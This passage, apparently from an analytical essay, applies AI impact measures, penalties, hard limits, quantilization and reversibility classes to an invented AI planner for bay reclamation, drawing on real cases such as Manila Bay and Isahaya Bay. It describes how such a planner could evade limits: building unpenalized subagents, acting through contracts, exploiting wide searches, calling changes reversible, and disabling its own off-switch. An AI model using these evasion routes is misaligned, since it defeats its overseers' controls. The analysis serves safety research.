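With a penalty weight of 0.9 on average loss, the designs score:

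- A: 10 − 0.9 × 4.0 = 6.4
- B: 8 − 0.9 × 1.4 = 6.74
- C: 6 − 0.9 × 1.0 = 5.1

The planner picks B. If nobody lists shorebirds, the average losses over the other four uses are 3.0 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.75 for C. A then scores 7.3, B 7.1 and C about 5.3, so the planner picks A, even though the formula, the weight and the other forecasts have not changed.

Real assessments have had similar omissions. Much of the official debate over Saemangeum concerned phosphate in the future reservoir, so a list based on that debate would have included water quality but might have left out the birds. A list based on existing monitoring can also leave out effects, as it would have at Hinkley Point C, which had no monitoring group for the environment.

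Listing a use doesn't help if the forecast for it is too optimistic. If the assessors again assume that nine in ten shorebirds will relocate, A scores 7.7 and B scores 7.2, so the planner picks A. This time, a reviewer who checks whether the list includes birds won't catch the error, because birds are on the list.

The same arithmetic works with reviewers' scores. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, add up how far each reviewer's score for an action differs from that reviewer's score for a cautious default. They say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes, and the irreversible closure of a bay could be one.

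### Harm that arrives late

The table gives one score per use, but a fishery may decline over decades. In their projections of delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues give the k-th step a weight of (1 − γ)γ^k. If each step is a year, a permanent harm that begins in year K then counts for

(1 − γ) × (γ^K + γ^(K+1) + …) = γ^K

of the same harm beginning at once. At a discount of 5 percent a year, γ is 0.95. Harm that begins after 50 years keeps 0.95^50 of its weight, or about 8 percent.

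In the original example, A led B by 2 units before harm was counted, but did 3 units more harm. If that harm begins in year 50, it counts as only 0.23 units and A wins. A delay of at least 8 years is enough to change the decision, because 3 × 0.95^8 is just under 2. A harm delayed by 80 years would keep less than 2 percent of its weight, yet the seabed of the western Wadden Sea was still adjusting to its dike after that long.

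A discount that looks mild can be severe if the steps are short. The gridworld experiments often used a factor of 0.99 per step. For a planner that makes one decision a day, this factor would give a harm one year away less than 3 percent of the weight of an immediate one (0.99^365).

A penalty that looks only one step ahead can miss almost all of a delayed effect. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a program will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose its one auxiliary goal earns a point for every step it stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250 points. Shutdown is worth nothing, so the penalty should be about 250. But Q assumes the best possible behavior after the first step. If the program does nothing now, its best plan is to disable the switch on the next step, which is worth 249 points,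 so the measured difference is only 1. Projecting both futures far enough, with no further action by the program, corrects the error. Turner and colleagues projected nine steps, so their penalty would have missed an effect that first appeared at the tenth.

Removing the discount altogether, by setting γ to 1, causes a different problem because R then depends only on whether a state can ever return. A mudflat that needs two centuries to recover counts the same as one that needs a week. It seems better to report losses by decade without a discount, and to show the growing uncertainty as a range. A discount rate makes sense for losses that money can compensate for, because money set aside today can earn interest, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a feeding ground that nobody can replace.

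### Who chooses the uses

The main objection to impact measures is that they all include value judgments, although part of their appeal was that they might make a system safe without anyone having to specify what people value. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI system runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty weight doesn't help, because the system either shuts the plant or risks poisoning the surroundings. A penalty on all change would also discourage beneficial side effects, such as capturing carbon dioxide. Attainable utility can include such distinctions only if someone designs goals that reflect them.

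Giving the five uses in the table equal weight is also a value judgment, and it is easy to manipulate. If a developer adds five uses that neither design affects, the average losses halve to 2.0 for A and 0.7 for B. A then scores 8.2 and B about 7.4, although nothing in the bay has changed. One defense is to use the largest loss instead of the average, because adding unaffected uses can't lower it. Naiff and Goel describe a similar measure, which takes the largest expected change in any of perhaps billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. However, a measure based on the largest loss counts destroying one use as much as destroying five.

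Setting the scales also takes judgment. Losing 30 dolphins counts for 5 points out of 10 on a scale based on the roughly 60 in Hong Kong waters, but only 0.12 on one based on the 2,500 in the wider estuary. Someone also has to decide whose uses count. *Be Considerate* (2021) explores rewards for preserving the options of others, and mentions a deer that could eat the vegetables in a garden. A designer may prefer to keep the deer out. On the bay, similar questions would arise about trawlers, sand miners and people who want to build on the marsh.

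The need for value judgments may also have a theoretical basis. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives a minimum amount of information about people's true goals that an objective must contain to produce a safe outcome. The minimum rises when safe outcomes may be unattainable. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of being attainable, a plan has to list about 100 of them. An impact penalty partly avoids this problem, because leaving the bay alone is nearly always possible. But doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when a sea wall is failing.

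Still, a measure can be useful without being free of values. An incomplete list can catch an unlisted harm if that harm usually accompanies a listed one. Turner and colleagues think this is why so few random goals were enough. In the invented bay, the fishery, the birds and the shipping channel all depend on the tide. Removing one use at a time from the list tests this protection. The planner still picks B when any single use other than shorebirds is removed, but B leads by only 7.10 to 7.08 without the fishery and 6.43 to 6.40 without navigation. This check takes minutes, and decision-makers could require it before they accept a planner's choice. They could also have the list published before the planner scores any designs, so that nobody can adjust it to favor one.

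A longer list would leave fewer gaps, but a complete one is impossible. If engineers divide a bay of 20 square kilometers into one-hectare squares and record only whether each is land or water, there are 2^2000 possible states, a number with more than 600 digits. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that exact relative reachability is impractical beyond gridworlds. They suggest using a set of representative states, with weights that could come from human feedback. The five uses are a small set of this kind, so the limit on computing power again raises the question of who chooses what to include.

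### Acting through others

A system may also keep its measured impact low by building a second machine, or subagent, that has no impact penalty. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) argues that this can undermine penalties such as attainable utility preservation. The subagent pursues the original goal while the first system stays idle. The first system's own abilities are then what they would be if it did nothing, so the measured change is small or zero.

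According to Naiff and Goel, a system can use a subagent to get around limits on gaining power, but not limits on losing it. This works only if the system does not control the subagent when the subagent starts to act, and if creating the subagent does not itself incur the full penalty. They consider these conditions easy to meet.

A construction planner could do this without building a robot, by awarding a contract for the dike to another firm's planner and then taking no further action. If the measure covers only the first planner's abilities, the closure may add almost nothing to its penalty. A table of what the bay provides is more robust, because the fishery loses 7 points whoever closes the gap. The baseline still matters. Once the contract is in force, the closure will go ahead even if the first planner does nothing more, so a step-by-step comparison has to include the whole forecast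 loss in the penalty for signing. The planner's overseers would therefore have to treat contracts, permits and orders as construction actions.

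## Penalties, hard limits and budgets under optimization

Once designers have a deviation measure, they must decide how the planner will use it. They can subtract the measured loss from each plan's score, rule out every plan whose loss exceeds a fixed level, or set a limit on the total loss from several projects. In the invented bay, the closing dike (A) had an average loss of 4.0 and a net benefit of 10, the separate cells (B) had a loss of 1.4 and a benefit of 8, and the offshore island (C) had a loss of 1.0 and a benefit of 6.

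### A price on impact

A penalty weight sets how much net benefit the planner will give up to avoid one point of average loss. Lindner and colleagues treat it as the third design choice, after the baseline and the deviation measure. With a weight of w, A scores 10 − 4w and B scores 8 − 1.4w, so the two tie when w is 2/2.6, or about 0.77. The other thresholds are calculated the same way.

| The planner picks | Weight, with the original benefits | Weight, with benefits ten times as large |
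|---|---|---|
| A: closing dike | Below 0.77 | Below 7.7 |
| B: separate cells | 0.77 to 5 | 7.7 to 50 |
| C: offshore island | 5 to 6 | 50 to 60 |
| Nothing | Above 6 | Above 60 |

The weight of 0.9 in the earlier example was only just high enough to rule out the dike. If the planner only draws up plans, a designer can look for a suitable weight by trial. The designer starts above 6, where the planner proposes building nothing, and lowers the weight until a proposal seems acceptable. The planner would propose C first, then B, then A, and whoever decides where to stop is deciding how much the fishery and the birds are worth.

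If every benefit figure is multiplied by ten, the system chooses the dike at a weight of 7, which used to prevent all construction. This can happen without any change to the bay, for example if someone switches from units of $10 million to units of $1 million, or if a developer inflates the forecast. The attainable utility formula doesn't prevent this, because it cancels the units of the auxiliary goals but not those of the reward.

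If a change of units makes the benefits ten times larger, multiplying the penalty's weight by ten corrects for it. A real rise in land prices is harder to deal with. If new land is worth ten times as much, a community may reasonably accept more damage to get it, and a penalty allows for that. But the price of land reflects what buyers will pay, and the buyers don't bear the loss of the fishery. A penalty also makes the bay's protection depend on the forecast of benefits, and such forecasts can be far too high, as with the coal mines in British Columbia.

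### A level no plan may exceed

A hard limit doesn't require an exchange rate between land and birds. If average loss is limited to 1.5, the planner rejects A and picks B, whether B is worth 8 or 80.

The limit also works when the planner makes either of the two mistakes that led it to choose the dike despite a penalty. Leaving shorebirds off the list cut A's average loss to 3.0, and assuming that nine in ten would relocate cut it to about 2.6, but both figures are well above 1.5.

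The limit makes much less sense for plans near it. Suppose a design has a net benefit of 20 and an average loss of 1.6. The planner must reject it and build B, giving up 12 units of benefit to avoid 0.2 points of loss. It would have to reject the design even if the net benefit were 2,000.

A hard limit alone gives the planner no reason to reduce harm that is already below the limit. If a wider tidal channel would cut B's loss from 1.4 to 0.8 and its benefit from 8 to 7.9, the planner would leave the channel narrow. Designers can fix this by also penalizing harm below the limit. With a penalty weight of 0.9, the wider channel scores 7.9 − 0.72 = 7.18, and the original B scores 6.74.

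A limit on the average also allows a plan to concentrate its damage. Navigation scores 6 out of 10 in the untouched bay, so a plan that ended navigation but harmed nothing else would lose only 1.2 points on average. A second limit could stop any single use from losing more than 4 points. B and C would pass, since their largest losses are 3 and 2 points, while A would fail on the fishery and the birds.

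### Limits that dredgers already work under

The Øresund link, a 16-kilometer bridge and tunnel between Denmark and Sweden, opened in 2000. Dredgers had to cut through extremely hard limestone, often in extreme weather, according to *Environmental Management and Monitoring at the Øresund Fixed Link*, published by IADC, the dredging companies' international association. The Danish and Swedish authorities' environmental requirements included a limit on sediment spill. As Hogh, Buxbom and Bojsen explain, spill meant suspended sediment that left the working zone, and it could not exceed 5 percent of the dredged material. The monitoring team had to calculate the spill to within 25 percent.

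The team measured the current with an instrument that sends out sound and picks up the echoes from drifting particles. Four optical probes recorded how cloudy the water was, and the team used water samples to convert cloudiness into milligrams of sediment per liter. Multiplying this concentration by the current speed and the cross-section of the plume gives the mass of sediment leaving each second.

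Suppose a dredger digs 800 tonnes an hour and creates a plume 100 meters wide and 8 meters deep, which carries 20 grams of sediment per cubic meter and moves at half a meter per second. The plume carries away 8 kilograms a second, or about 29 tonnes an hour, so the measured spill is 3.6 percent. If that measurement could be off by 25 percent, the true spill is between 2.7 and 4.5 percent, which is within the 5 percent limit. But a measured spill of 4.5 percent could really be 5.6 percent. To be sure of complying, a contractor would have to keep the measured spill at or below 4 percent.

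According to EcoShape, a Dutch network for nature-based hydraulic engineering, the contractors never exceeded the limit on mean spill, partly because they were clearly responsible for meeting it. Engineers also had to keep the finished link from blocking the flow of water through the strait. Late in construction, they recalculated the link's effect from its actual geometry and adjusted the compensating dredging. This achieved no net blockage without more digging than necessary.

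Spill is convenient to limit because a crew can measure it within hours and adjust its work. IADC calls this feedback monitoring and distinguishes it from compliance monitoring, which checks whether the work stays within legal and contractual restrictions. But a spill limit only restricts how much sediment is released, and the damage to mussels or eelgrass also depends on where the sediment goes. A percentage is also a poor limit for an optimizer, because a planner could increase its allowance by digging more than it needed. At 5%, dredging 1 million tonnes allows 50,000 tonnes of spill, and dredging 2 million allows 100,000.

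In *Environmental impact assessment of marine dredging proposals* (2021), Western Australia's Environmental Protection Authority asks developers to map three zones around the work. Damage to seabed life is worst in the zone of high impact and less severe in the zone of moderate impact. In the outer zone of influence, plumes may cloud the water at times, but developers expect no detectable harm to seabed life. Developers also show the range within which the boundaries of the two inner zones could realistically fall. Management targets differ by zone.

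The weakness of these zones is that developers are responsible for the predictions behind them. Overpredictions like those in the Pilbara could make the zone of acceptable damage larger than necessary. An optimizer that drew its own zones and then worked within them would gain from forecasting more harm than it expected. Somebody else should therefore draw the zones, or at least choose the thresholds. The authority's guidance now includes default thresholds from the dredging research program, which developers can use if they have no better data for their site. This guidance covers only damage to seabed life from removal, burial and sediment. Currents and marine wildlife are covered by other guidance.

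### Budgets shared among projects

Suppose three developers each want to build a version of B in different parts of a large bay. Each project has an average loss of 1.4, which is under the limit of 1.5. If the losses add up, the total is 4.2, which is more than the 4.0 that ruled out the dike. One developer could also get under the limit by splitting a project with a loss of 2.8 into two applications.

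A shared budget closes this gap and can also change which design is best. A budget of 3.0 allows the bay two projects of design B, worth 16 units together, or three of design C, worth 18. If the authority approves applications in the order they arrive, the first two developers will probably propose B, because it is worth more to each of them, and the third will get nothing.

The builders of the Fehmarnbelt tunnel between Denmark and Germany used a budget of this kind for sediment. According to IADC, they set a total for the whole project in advance, then divided it among months, seasons and eight monitoring areas. With only a total, a planner could use the whole budget where and when dredging was cheapest, which might be beside a spawning ground in spring.

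The combined loss from several projects often differs from the sum of their separate losses. The first few projects in a bay may leave enough open water for a river to drain after a storm, but the next one may block the drainage. A bay-wide budget therefore requires someone to forecast the effects of combinations of projects before the projects start.

The Philippine government attempted such a forecast for Manila Bay. In August 2023, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. suspended 21 reclamation projects there, as Manila Bulletin's *DENR* (2025) recounts. According to the Presidential Communications Office, the environment secretary said the government wanted to examine their environmental and social impacts. The environment department commissioned marine scientists to assess the projects as a group.

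The scientists' first findings came out in April 2025. De Villa's *21 Manila Bay reclamation projects equal area of 2 cities* lists two projects under construction, 12 approved and seven proposed, with about 6,100 hectares of new land in all. The scientists concluded that the new land would weaken the bay's circulation and trap pollutants near the reclamation sites. It would also make floodwater drain more slowly from the surrounding cities, some of which already take up to 16 hours to drain. Yet the bay is still productive. In 2024 its fishers caught 2 to 4 kilograms an hour, compared with 1 to 2 kilograms in several other Philippine fishing grounds.

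Soriano and Luna write in *Part 2* that the scientists modeled three cases: the two projects under way, those two plus the 12 approved, and all 21. This is the right kind of calculation for a budget, because it includes effects that no developer would find by studying one site. But the government can't use it to decide which approved projects to allow, because there are 4,096 ways to choose among the 12 and the three cases cover only two of them, none and all. Soriano and Luna, lawyers who campaign for public access to the study, wrote in January 2026 that the authorities were still withholding it until a second phase could confirm the results.

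The government also let some projects proceed before it had finished the assessment. Rappler's *PRA exempts Pasay reclamation projects from suspension order* reports that two projects in Pasay, of 265 and 360 hectares, were allowed to resume because they complied with their own permits. This tested each project separately, although the suspension was supposed to go beyond that.

According to Manila Bulletin's *Phase 1 of impact study in* (2025), the environment secretary expected the second phase to take about a year. The flood-modeling leader's page, *Cumulative Impact Assessment of Reclamation on the Rehabilitation of Manila Bay*, lists November 2025 as the phase's end date, but a new secretary said in December that it was still under way. Officials were then comparing the first results with each developer's submitted documents, and planned to require further studies or mitigation where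 they found gaps. This may improve individual projects, but it doesn't set a total limit for them to share.

In June 2026, Inosante reported in *PRA* (2026) that the Philippine Reclamation Authority had confirmed that two more suspensions had ended. One applied to the 318-hectare Manila Waterfront City, which still had requirements to meet before work could start. The other applied to a project at Bacoor, which had shrunk from 90 to 67.4 hectares because of legal claims in the area. These two projects and the Pasay projects cover about 1,010 hectares, or a sixth of the area in the assessment. Other suspensions remained. The authority both processes reclamation proposals and earns revenue from the projects, and it cited that revenue as a reason they would continue.

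The next day, Santos (2026) reported in *Pamalakaya warns Manila Bay reclamation resumption may worsen flooding, threaten livelihoods* that a fishers' group had objected, saying every project should wait for the unfinished assessment. In September, a columnist in Inquirer's *Reclamation and flooding* (2026) was still asking what had become of the investigation. If the government sets a budget, the projects that went ahead first will already have used part of it.

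### How a wide search gets past a limit

Each of these methods compares plans using forecasts, and forecasts contain errors. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too favorable, because a lucky error can help make an option look best. For example, if three options are all truly worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85.

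Suppose the planner in the invented bay generates variants of a partial dike. Each variant would cause an average loss of 2.0, so each should fail the limit of 1.5. The forecasts are right on average, with independent errors whose standard deviation is 0.2. Any given variant passes only if its forecast is at least 2.5 standard deviations too low, which happens about 0.6 percent of the time.

| Variants the planner tries | Lowest forecast loss, on average | Chance that at least one passes |
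|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1.69 | 6% |
| 100 | 1.50 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 1.35 | 99.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.12 | Almost 100% |

If the planner tries ten variants, the one with the best forecast usually fails. The best of 1,000 has a forecast loss of about 1.35 and passes easily, though it is actually no better than the rest. The planner gets this result only by trying more plans, without tampering with the forecasting model, and a reviewer who sees just the winning plan and its forecast will find nothing suspicious.

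The errors are rarely independent, because one model produces all the forecasts. If the variants share half of the error variance, the unshared error has a standard deviation of only 0.14, and the best-looking of 1,000 variants appears to have a loss of about 1.54. But the shared error affects every variant in the same direction, so if it makes the forecasts too low, many variants may pass at once. Models also tend to be less reliable for designs unlike those used to calibrate them, and a wide search will produce more such designs.

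An error of this kind does less damage under a penalty. With a weight of 0.9, underestimating the loss by 0.65 raises a plan's score by about 0.6 units, so a wrong choice lowers the true score by at most that amount if the planner's other forecasts are correct. Under a hard limit, the same error lets a forbidden plan pass, and the planner may choose it for its higher benefit. Under a budget, errors add up across projects. Three projects, each chosen from 1,000 variants, would appear to use about 4.05 points but would actually use 6.0.

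### What happens to things the objective omits

More accurate forecasts would reduce the optimizer's curse, but they don't help with something the objective leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modeled a system whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people value. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. They proved that in this model, if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level.

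As long as an attribute omitted from the objective is above its minimum, the system can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase something the objective includes. The objective therefore gives the system no incentive to stop until the omitted attribute reaches its minimum.

Suppose a planner divides 12 square kilometers among new land, fishing grounds and mudflats for birds. Each use is worth the square root of its area, so each added square kilometer is worth less than the one before. The planner's objective leaves out the value of the mudflats.

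| Stage | Land | Fishing | Birds | Planner's score | Value including birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.35 | 5.69 |
| Partway | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| End | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The planner improves the bay at first and then makes it worse than it was originally, while its own score rises throughout. Early results could therefore give people misplaced confidence in the objective. A hard limit on fishing losses wouldn't help, because the final plan leaves the bay with more fishing grounds than it had at the start.

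The assumption that the system can always trade one attribute for another is strong. In a real bay, the birds and fish depend on the same tide, so protecting the fishery gives the birds some protection, but a wide search may find unusual designs that keep the fishery and still sacrifice the birds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping omitted attributes close to their current levels, which is what impact measures try to do, or having people revise the objective as the work proceeds, which helps the birds only if it happens before they are gone.

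### What the remedies cost

The simplest protection against the optimizer's curse is to consider fewer candidates. If the planner tries ten variants instead of 1,000, the chance that a bad one passes falls from 99.8 percent to 6 percent. But a smaller search may also miss good designs. If one design in 200 has a low loss, a search of 1,000 will almost certainly include at least one, while a search of ten has a 5 percent chance of doing so. The count has to include candidates that the planner discarded along the way, since ten finalists from a search of 100,000 offer no protection.

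A regulator could instead allow a wide search and demand a larger safety margin. The lowest of ten forecasts is too low by about 0.31 on average, and the lowest of 1,000 by about 0.65. Subtracting the first margin from the limit of 1.5 gives 1.19, so B fails and the planner builds C. The second margin lowers the limit to 0.85, at which C fails too and the planner builds nothing. Wide searches would therefore make even good designs hard to approve. A regulator also may not know how many candidates the software considered.

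Smith and Winkler recommend a correction that doesn't depend on the number of candidates. It moves each forecast toward the average for designs of the same kind:

corrected forecast = m + (f − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here f is the original forecast, m the average true loss for such designs, τ the standard deviation of their true losses and σ that of the forecasting error. With m at 2.0, τ at 0.1 and σ at 0.2, a forecast of 1.35 becomes 1.87 and exceeds the limit. But a design that really is exceptional also fails, because a correct forecast of 1.0 becomes 1.8. The correction also requires good estimates of m, τ and σ, which have to come from the outcomes of past projects. Few people have checked environmental forecasts against those outcomes, so the estimates would be rough.

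Another remedy is to test the winning plan with a second model that the optimizer has never used. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's and the same size, a bad variant has a 0.6 percent chance of passing. For a project that costs billions, building another model is probably worth the expense. But two models that rely on the same bird survey share its errors. A second test can also reject good plans. B, whose true loss is 1.4, would fail 31 percent of the time.

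The second model loses its value if the planner can keep submitting plans until one passes. About six of 1,000 bad variants pass the first model, and submitting all six gives a 4 percent chance that at least one also passes the second. With 100,000 bad variants, about 620 pass the first model, and the chance rises to 98 percent. Reviewers should allow only a few submissions and withhold detailed results from the optimizer, though this makes it harder for developers to learn why a plan was rejected.

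Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed quantilization, which changes how a system searches for a plan. The system ranks a collection of ordinary plans, such as those human engineers might draw up, and chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction q instead of always taking the highest-scoring option. If q is one-tenth, the system is at most ten times as likely to choose any particular plan as someone picking at random from the whole collection. Its expected harm is therefore also at most ten times that of a random ordinary plan.

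In the example of the partial dikes, 0.6 percent of all variants pass by luck. A quantilizer that picks from the tenth with the lowest forecasts has about a 6 percent chance of choosing one of them, however many variants it generates. This bound is more valuable against rare disasters. Suppose one ordinary design in 10,000 has a hidden flaw that would cause a loss of 1,000 units but raises the design's score. A system that always takes the highest score might choose such a design every time. The quantilizer would choose one at most once in 1,000 times, for an expected loss of no more than 1 unit.

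This protection usually results in a worse plan, because the system uses a typical plan from the top tenth instead of the best one. Choosing from a smaller fraction improves the plan but weakens the bound. At one plan in 1,000, the expected loss from the hidden flaw could reach 100 units. The guarantee also depends on how safe the ordinary plans are. Human engineers designed the walls across the Zuiderzee and Saemangeum, so a quantilizer that started from past reclamation projects could still choose to close the bay.

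## When a physical change counts as reversible

A limit on an AI planner might reasonably treat reversible changes more leniently, because a loss that people can undo next year is less serious than the same loss lasting for centuries. But this would give the planner an incentive to describe its changes as reversible. It could describe almost any closing dike that way, since engineers can dig through a dike or fit it with gates, even though letting the water back in may not restore anything else.

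### What a claim of reversibility has to include

A change is reversible if a named party can restore the earlier state at a stated cost, within a stated time and with a stated degree of certainty. Suppose engineers in the invented bay breach design A's closing dike. The tide might return within weeks and the shellfish within ten years, though the shellfish recovery is doubtful, and a bird population that had died out would not return. Anyone who calls the closure reversible therefore has to specify what would be restored.

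Legal authority, cost and time matter just as much. A city may own the dike but not the houses behind it, so it could have the equipment to let the sea in but no right to do so. With no limit on cost, almost any physical change is reversible, because dredgers could remove a finished island load by load. And a recovery that takes 80 years will come too late to help a fisher who is 50 today.

Compensation is different from restoration. A developer who destroys a mudflat and creates a marsh elsewhere may have compensated for the loss, if the people entitled to decide accept the marsh as a substitute, but the mudflat is still gone. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, make the same distinction for software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email and databases. An agent can exactly undo creating a file by deleting it, but it can only send a correction after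 a mistaken email.

It follows from Zhai and colleagues' definitions that no planning method can avoid the cost of compensation once an agent has taken a step that needs it. A more capable planner may avoid a harmful closure, but it can't make an existing one cheap to undo. Other tools, such as removable dike sections, can help make closures cheaper to undo.

Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that either change nothing or have exactly reversible effects. This would be a poor measure for a construction planner, because a planner with 99 harmless tools and one that closes the bay would have a ratio of 0.99.

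### Possible return and guaranteed return

Earlier work by Med and colleagues (2024) distinguished two kinds of reversibility for actions with uncertain results. An action is weakly reversible if, whatever its outcome, some course of events leads back to the earlier state. It is strongly reversible if some plan guarantees a return. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, attach a cost to each:

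weak cost = the cheapest way back from the worst outcome

strong cost = the most expensive way back that the plan allows, from any outcome

In both cases, they use the plan that makes the figure as low as possible.

Their example is an agent that shops online. Returning a delivered item costs 10 units and every other step costs 1. Suppose the agent orders an item and then wants to go back to having it in the cart but not ordered. If the item has already shipped, the agent has to return it, search for it again and put it back in the cart, so the weak cost is 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. But the item may sell out just before it reaches the cart, and each time that happens, the agent spends another 2 units on searching and trying again. This can happen any number of times, so the strong cost has no upper limit, even though the agent will eventually succeed.

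Replanting a seagrass meadow could be similar. Suppose each attempt costs 2 units and works half the time. The weak cost is 2 and the average cost is 4, but no budget is certain to be enough. After five attempts, which cost 10 units, there is still a 1 in 32 chance that the meadow has not returned. Canonaco and colleagues don't use probabilities, because the planning models they study don't include them. A regulator could ask for the cost that would restore the meadow in, say, 95 percent of cases, which here is 10 units.

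The guarantee also assumes what they call fairness, which means that if the agent repeats an action forever, each of its possible outcomes will keep occurring. This is reasonable for an item that goes in and out of stock. It is much less safe for seagrass, because several attempts may fail for the same reason, such as water too murky for the plants to grow, and further attempts will then fail too.

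Canonaco and colleagues tested their method on 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. They found a possible way back for 900, but could set a fixed limit on the worst-case cost for only 383 of these. For another 506, they found a plan that guaranteed a return but had no fixed maximum cost. They showed that 158 actions were irreversible and could not classify the other 813. These proportions probably don't hold elsewhere, since 504 of the 506 came from a single problem set.

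One of their tests would be easy to use on real projects. If even an optimistic estimate of the cost of reversing a change exceeds the budget, the claim that it is reversible fails without further analysis. For example, if dredging the sand out of a site would cost 6 units and the regulator allows 5, nobody needs to forecast whether the birds would return.

### Undoing a change without erasing later work

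*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of software agents into five classes. The last column gives examples of how the classes apply to a bay.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Running a model of the tides |
| R1: restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Editing a saved dredging schedule |
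| R2: compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Booking a dredger that the agent can cancel for a fee |
| R3: hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Filling a cell with sand |
| R4: irreversible | Nobody can recall the change or compensate for it | Destroying the last colony of a species |

Class R1 covers changes that meet three conditions: someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the change. A log of past actions may meet the first condition without meeting the others.

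In one set of tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's in all four versions of the test. A more careful method compared the versions of the file and removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged.

Tests with other tools had similar results. In Git, which tracks versions of files, the usual command for undoing the latest change removed a colleague's newer change from the project's history and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that only compared the two states would have found nothing wrong. A safeguard that looked for later changes blocked the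 deletion.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so the cases don't show how often such losses happen. People may also disagree about which class applies. When a reviewer rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings an AI had suggested, only 75 ratings matched the researchers' own list. The reviewer put 67 of the other tools in a higher class and six in a lower one. The differences came partly from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders had noticed the change. People would have to make the same kinds of assumptions about a bay.

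### What carries over to a bay

A saved copy of a file contains everything needed to restore it, but a survey of a mudflat can't be used to recreate the mudflat. The survey only describes it, and only from small samples. Two hundred samples of a tenth of a square meter each would cover one millionth of a 20-square-kilometer bay.

Nobody can fill the gaps in the record afterward. Canonaco and colleagues discuss a general form of this problem. If an action turns several different starting states into the same result, no single procedure can restore the right one every time. For example, burying a rich mussel bed and a bare patch of mud under sand leaves the same flat surface over both.

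The condition about authority is also hard to meet. A port authority can call back its own dredgers, but reopening a bay may require consent from landowners, farmers and neighboring towns. A planner has even less authority, so it can only report what others would have to agree to.

The third condition fails first. In software, an outside party is usually someone who reads a message or copies a file. In a bay, outside parties include fish that leave, birds that starve, rivers that drop their silt in new places and people who buy houses. Opening Saemangeum's wall to the full tide would not bring back the great knots that presumably died after the wall closed. A change can also become irreversible without any further action by the planner, so a claim of reversibility needs an expiry date.

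In the software scheme, Waghmare and Sufi classify an action by its worst effect. That rule works badly here. Every design for the invented bay permanently buries some animals, so all three might end up in R4 and look equally bad, as they did under the unreachability measure. Classifying each effect separately makes more sense.

### The gates of Isahaya Bay

In April 1997, Japan's agriculture ministry closed off Isahaya Bay, an arm of the Ariake Sea in the country's southwest, with a 7-kilometer dike. The area behind the dike covered about 3,550 hectares, including 1,550 hectares of tidal flats. Most of it became a freshwater reservoir, and part became farmland. The Japan Times' *Court rules Isahaya Bay floodgates must remain closed* (2018) gives the cost as ¥253 billion for 670 hectares of fields and the reservoir. Farming began in April 2008.

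The dike has two sets of gates, 250 meters wide in total. Operators open them at low tide to let river water out and keep the reservoir about a meter below sea level. WWF Japan's campaign pamphlet *諫早湾開門 本当に大丈夫なの？* (2011) explains that the dispute is about letting seawater in.

The local authorities wanted the dike for protection as well as for land. Nagasaki Prefecture's *国営諫早湾干拓事業について* (2024), a briefing for a visiting minister, describes 600 years of reclamation around the bay. Earlier generations gained 3,500 hectares, of which 2,700 are no more than 2.5 meters above sea level. The tide used to leave 5 to 6 centimeters of mud a year, which blocked the drains until people dug it out by hand. A low reservoir lets this land drain and leaves room for floodwater.

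Fishers outside the dike blamed it for poor catches. After the seaweed harvest failed in the winter of 2000–2001, a committee of experts recommended opening the gates for a series of tests, some of them long. The ministry opened them once, for about four weeks in 2002, and concluded that the closure hadn't caused the failure. Critics said four weeks was too short to tell.

The fishers sued, and in June 2008 the Saga District Court ruled in their favor. It ordered the state to open the gates within three years of a final judgment and keep them open for five years, except when they had to be closed to prevent a disaster. The state still denied that the closure had harmed the fisheries, according to The Japan Times' *Fishermen win round one* (2008). A higher court upheld the order in December 2010. Prime Minister Naoto Kan, a longtime critic of the project, chose not to appeal, so the judgment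 became final and the state had until December 2013 to open the gates.

### Orders to open and orders to stay shut

By then people had been farming behind the dike for years, using water from the reservoir. Farmers, residents and some fishers from inside the bay asked the Nagasaki District Court to stop the opening because they feared flooding, salt damage and the loss of their irrigation water. In November 2013, a month before the deadline, the court ordered the state not to open the gates.

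In April 2014 the Saga court ordered the state to pay each of 49 fishers ¥10,000 for every day the gates stayed shut, or ¥490,000 a day in total. In June the Nagasaki court set a penalty of ¥490,000 a day if the state opened them. The Supreme Court rejected the state's appeals against both orders on the same day in January 2015. The Saga court later doubled its rate, but the state kept the gates shut, and by July 2018 it had paid ¥1.23 billion. The Fukuoka High Court described these events in a March 2022 judgment.

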